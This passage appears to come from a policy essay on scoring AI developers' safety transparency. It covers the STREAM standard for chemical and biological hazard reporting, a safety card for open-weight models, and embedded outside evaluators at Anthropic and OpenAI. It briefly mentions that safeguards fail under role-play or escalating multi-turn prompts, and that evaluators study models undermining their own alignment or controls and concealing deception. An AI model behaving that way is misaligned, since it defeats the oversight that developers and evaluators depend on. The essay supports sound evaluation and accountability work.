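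Open-weight models arguably belong in the higher tier at a lower level of capability than closed models. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue that thorough reporting of hazard tests is especially important for open-weight releases, which are often irreversible. A lower threshold would make high scores harder for open developers to earn, but it would not penalize openness itself if they could earn the extra points by testing before release.

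### STREAM and the safety card

A longer list of hazard items is of little use if one vague sentence can satisfy each of them. STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose, sets out what a developer should report about a test of chemical or biological capabilities. They drew it up with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and frontier companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

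- the threat that the test is meant to detect
- how the testers built and graded it
- how they tried to get the best performance out of the model
- the results and their uncertainty
- a comparison, usually with human experts
- what the developer concludes from the results

A developer earns 1, 0.5 or 0 points on each criterion. To get full marks for explaining the threat, for example, the developer has to name the kind of attacker and the ability of concern, and justify the test as a measure of that ability. Another criterion covers which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the developer chose them before running the test. All the information has to be in one document, so readers don't have to search for it.

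A developer can keep hazardous details private without losing points if it shares the details with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body vouches for them in the report. This is better than accepting a developer's claim that the details are proprietary.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were partly met by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. None specified what evidence would disprove the company's conclusions about the model's abilities.

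The missing details can change how dangerous a model looks. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement the easier format had hidden. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' results, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the rest.

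STREAM doesn't measure risk, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. A badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it well enough for readers to spot the flaws. STREAM's first version doesn't cover red-teaming or human uplift trials. It also has nothing to grade if a developer ran no tests, so a scorer who left out such developers would reward them for not testing. A scorer who combined STREAM with capability tiers could give a zero to a highly capable model that had no hazard tests and excuse a weak model that had none.

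Chae and colleagues designed their safety card for open-weight models, most of which fall below the computing thresholds in the European and Californian laws. The card has three main parts. "Heritage" covers the models a new one derives from, including any whose output the developer used for training. "Alignment provenance" covers what shaped the new model's refusals and values. "Operational safety evaluation" is meant to replace general warnings with the tests used, the failures observed and the conditions under which safeguards stop working, such as when a user sets up a role-play or escalates over several messages.

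Heritage matters because a developer may copy another model's refusals without knowing how reliable they are. If many models learned from the same source, a weakness found in one is worth checking for in the others. The card would work best if developers also adopted standard usage policies and licences that make those policies enforceable, as Chae and colleagues recommend. But developers could leave the difficult fields empty, as many already do with model cards, and even a complete card can't stop someone who ignores the licence.

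### Evaluators inside the companies

Better forms can't show whether a developer has described its work accurately. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from the non-profit METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors if published, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. METR's staff can examine this information and publish only their conclusions.

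Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over those conclusions. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR's earlier work with Anthropic shows what a rubric can miss. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In a confidential version that METR was allowed to read, Anthropic gave a central estimate of slightly under a twofold speedup and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would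 have been more informative. A scorer would have given Anthropic the point for either wording. Brinsa complains that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence behind it.

Outside review can also improve a document. After examining part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version. METR published its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences.

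OpenAI followed in November with agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

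These arrangements are narrower than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of that promise.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can hold Anthropic to account at all. Gyges, one of the critics who had accused the first Transparency Index of bias against open models, points out that METR acknowledges its staff's strong social ties to AI company employees and shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator, but they matter less if a scorer only wants to know whether a particular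 statement is accurate, because a biased evaluator with access to the evidence may still find errors that outsiders can't.

Scorers also can't tell whether redacted text would change a report's conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a statement that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. Apollo Research has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. A scorer could require such a statement before counting an outside review as confirmation.

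If evaluators checked one claim at a time, their results would fit most easily into a rubric. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims and report the results publicly. A scorer could then mark each hazard disclosure as confirmed, unchecked or contradicted, and remove the point for any that were contradicted.

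### Who would check small open projects?

Giving extra points for confirmed claims would favour companies that can host evaluators. Apollo Research's pilot amounts to 24 person-months of work on one question at one company. Even at one person-week per model, a team of six would need about 83 weeks to check the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, and the list would change in that time.

Automated scoring is far cheaper, but a program like the one Mamirov and colleagues built looks for documents and can't check whether their contents are true. A small group could also find STREAM's rule on secret details harder to use, because it may not know anyone at a government institute who would vouch for its tests.

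One advantage of fully open projects is that outsiders can test them without permission or access to the developer's office. With Olmo 3's weights, data and evaluation code, another university could rerun the published tests and look for test questions in the training text. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An open release makes repeatable tests possible, but someone with expertise still has to run them, and few people have a reason to do so for an obscure model.

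Sorting models into capability tiers would make the testing manageable. A public institute or a model-sharing site could run inexpensive automatic tests on popular open models and send only the most capable ones to specialists for hazard testing. For a model like Olmo 3, confirming that it is far below the frontier might be enough. A scorer could give small projects credit for releasing what a tester needs, and record separately whether anyone has tested the model.
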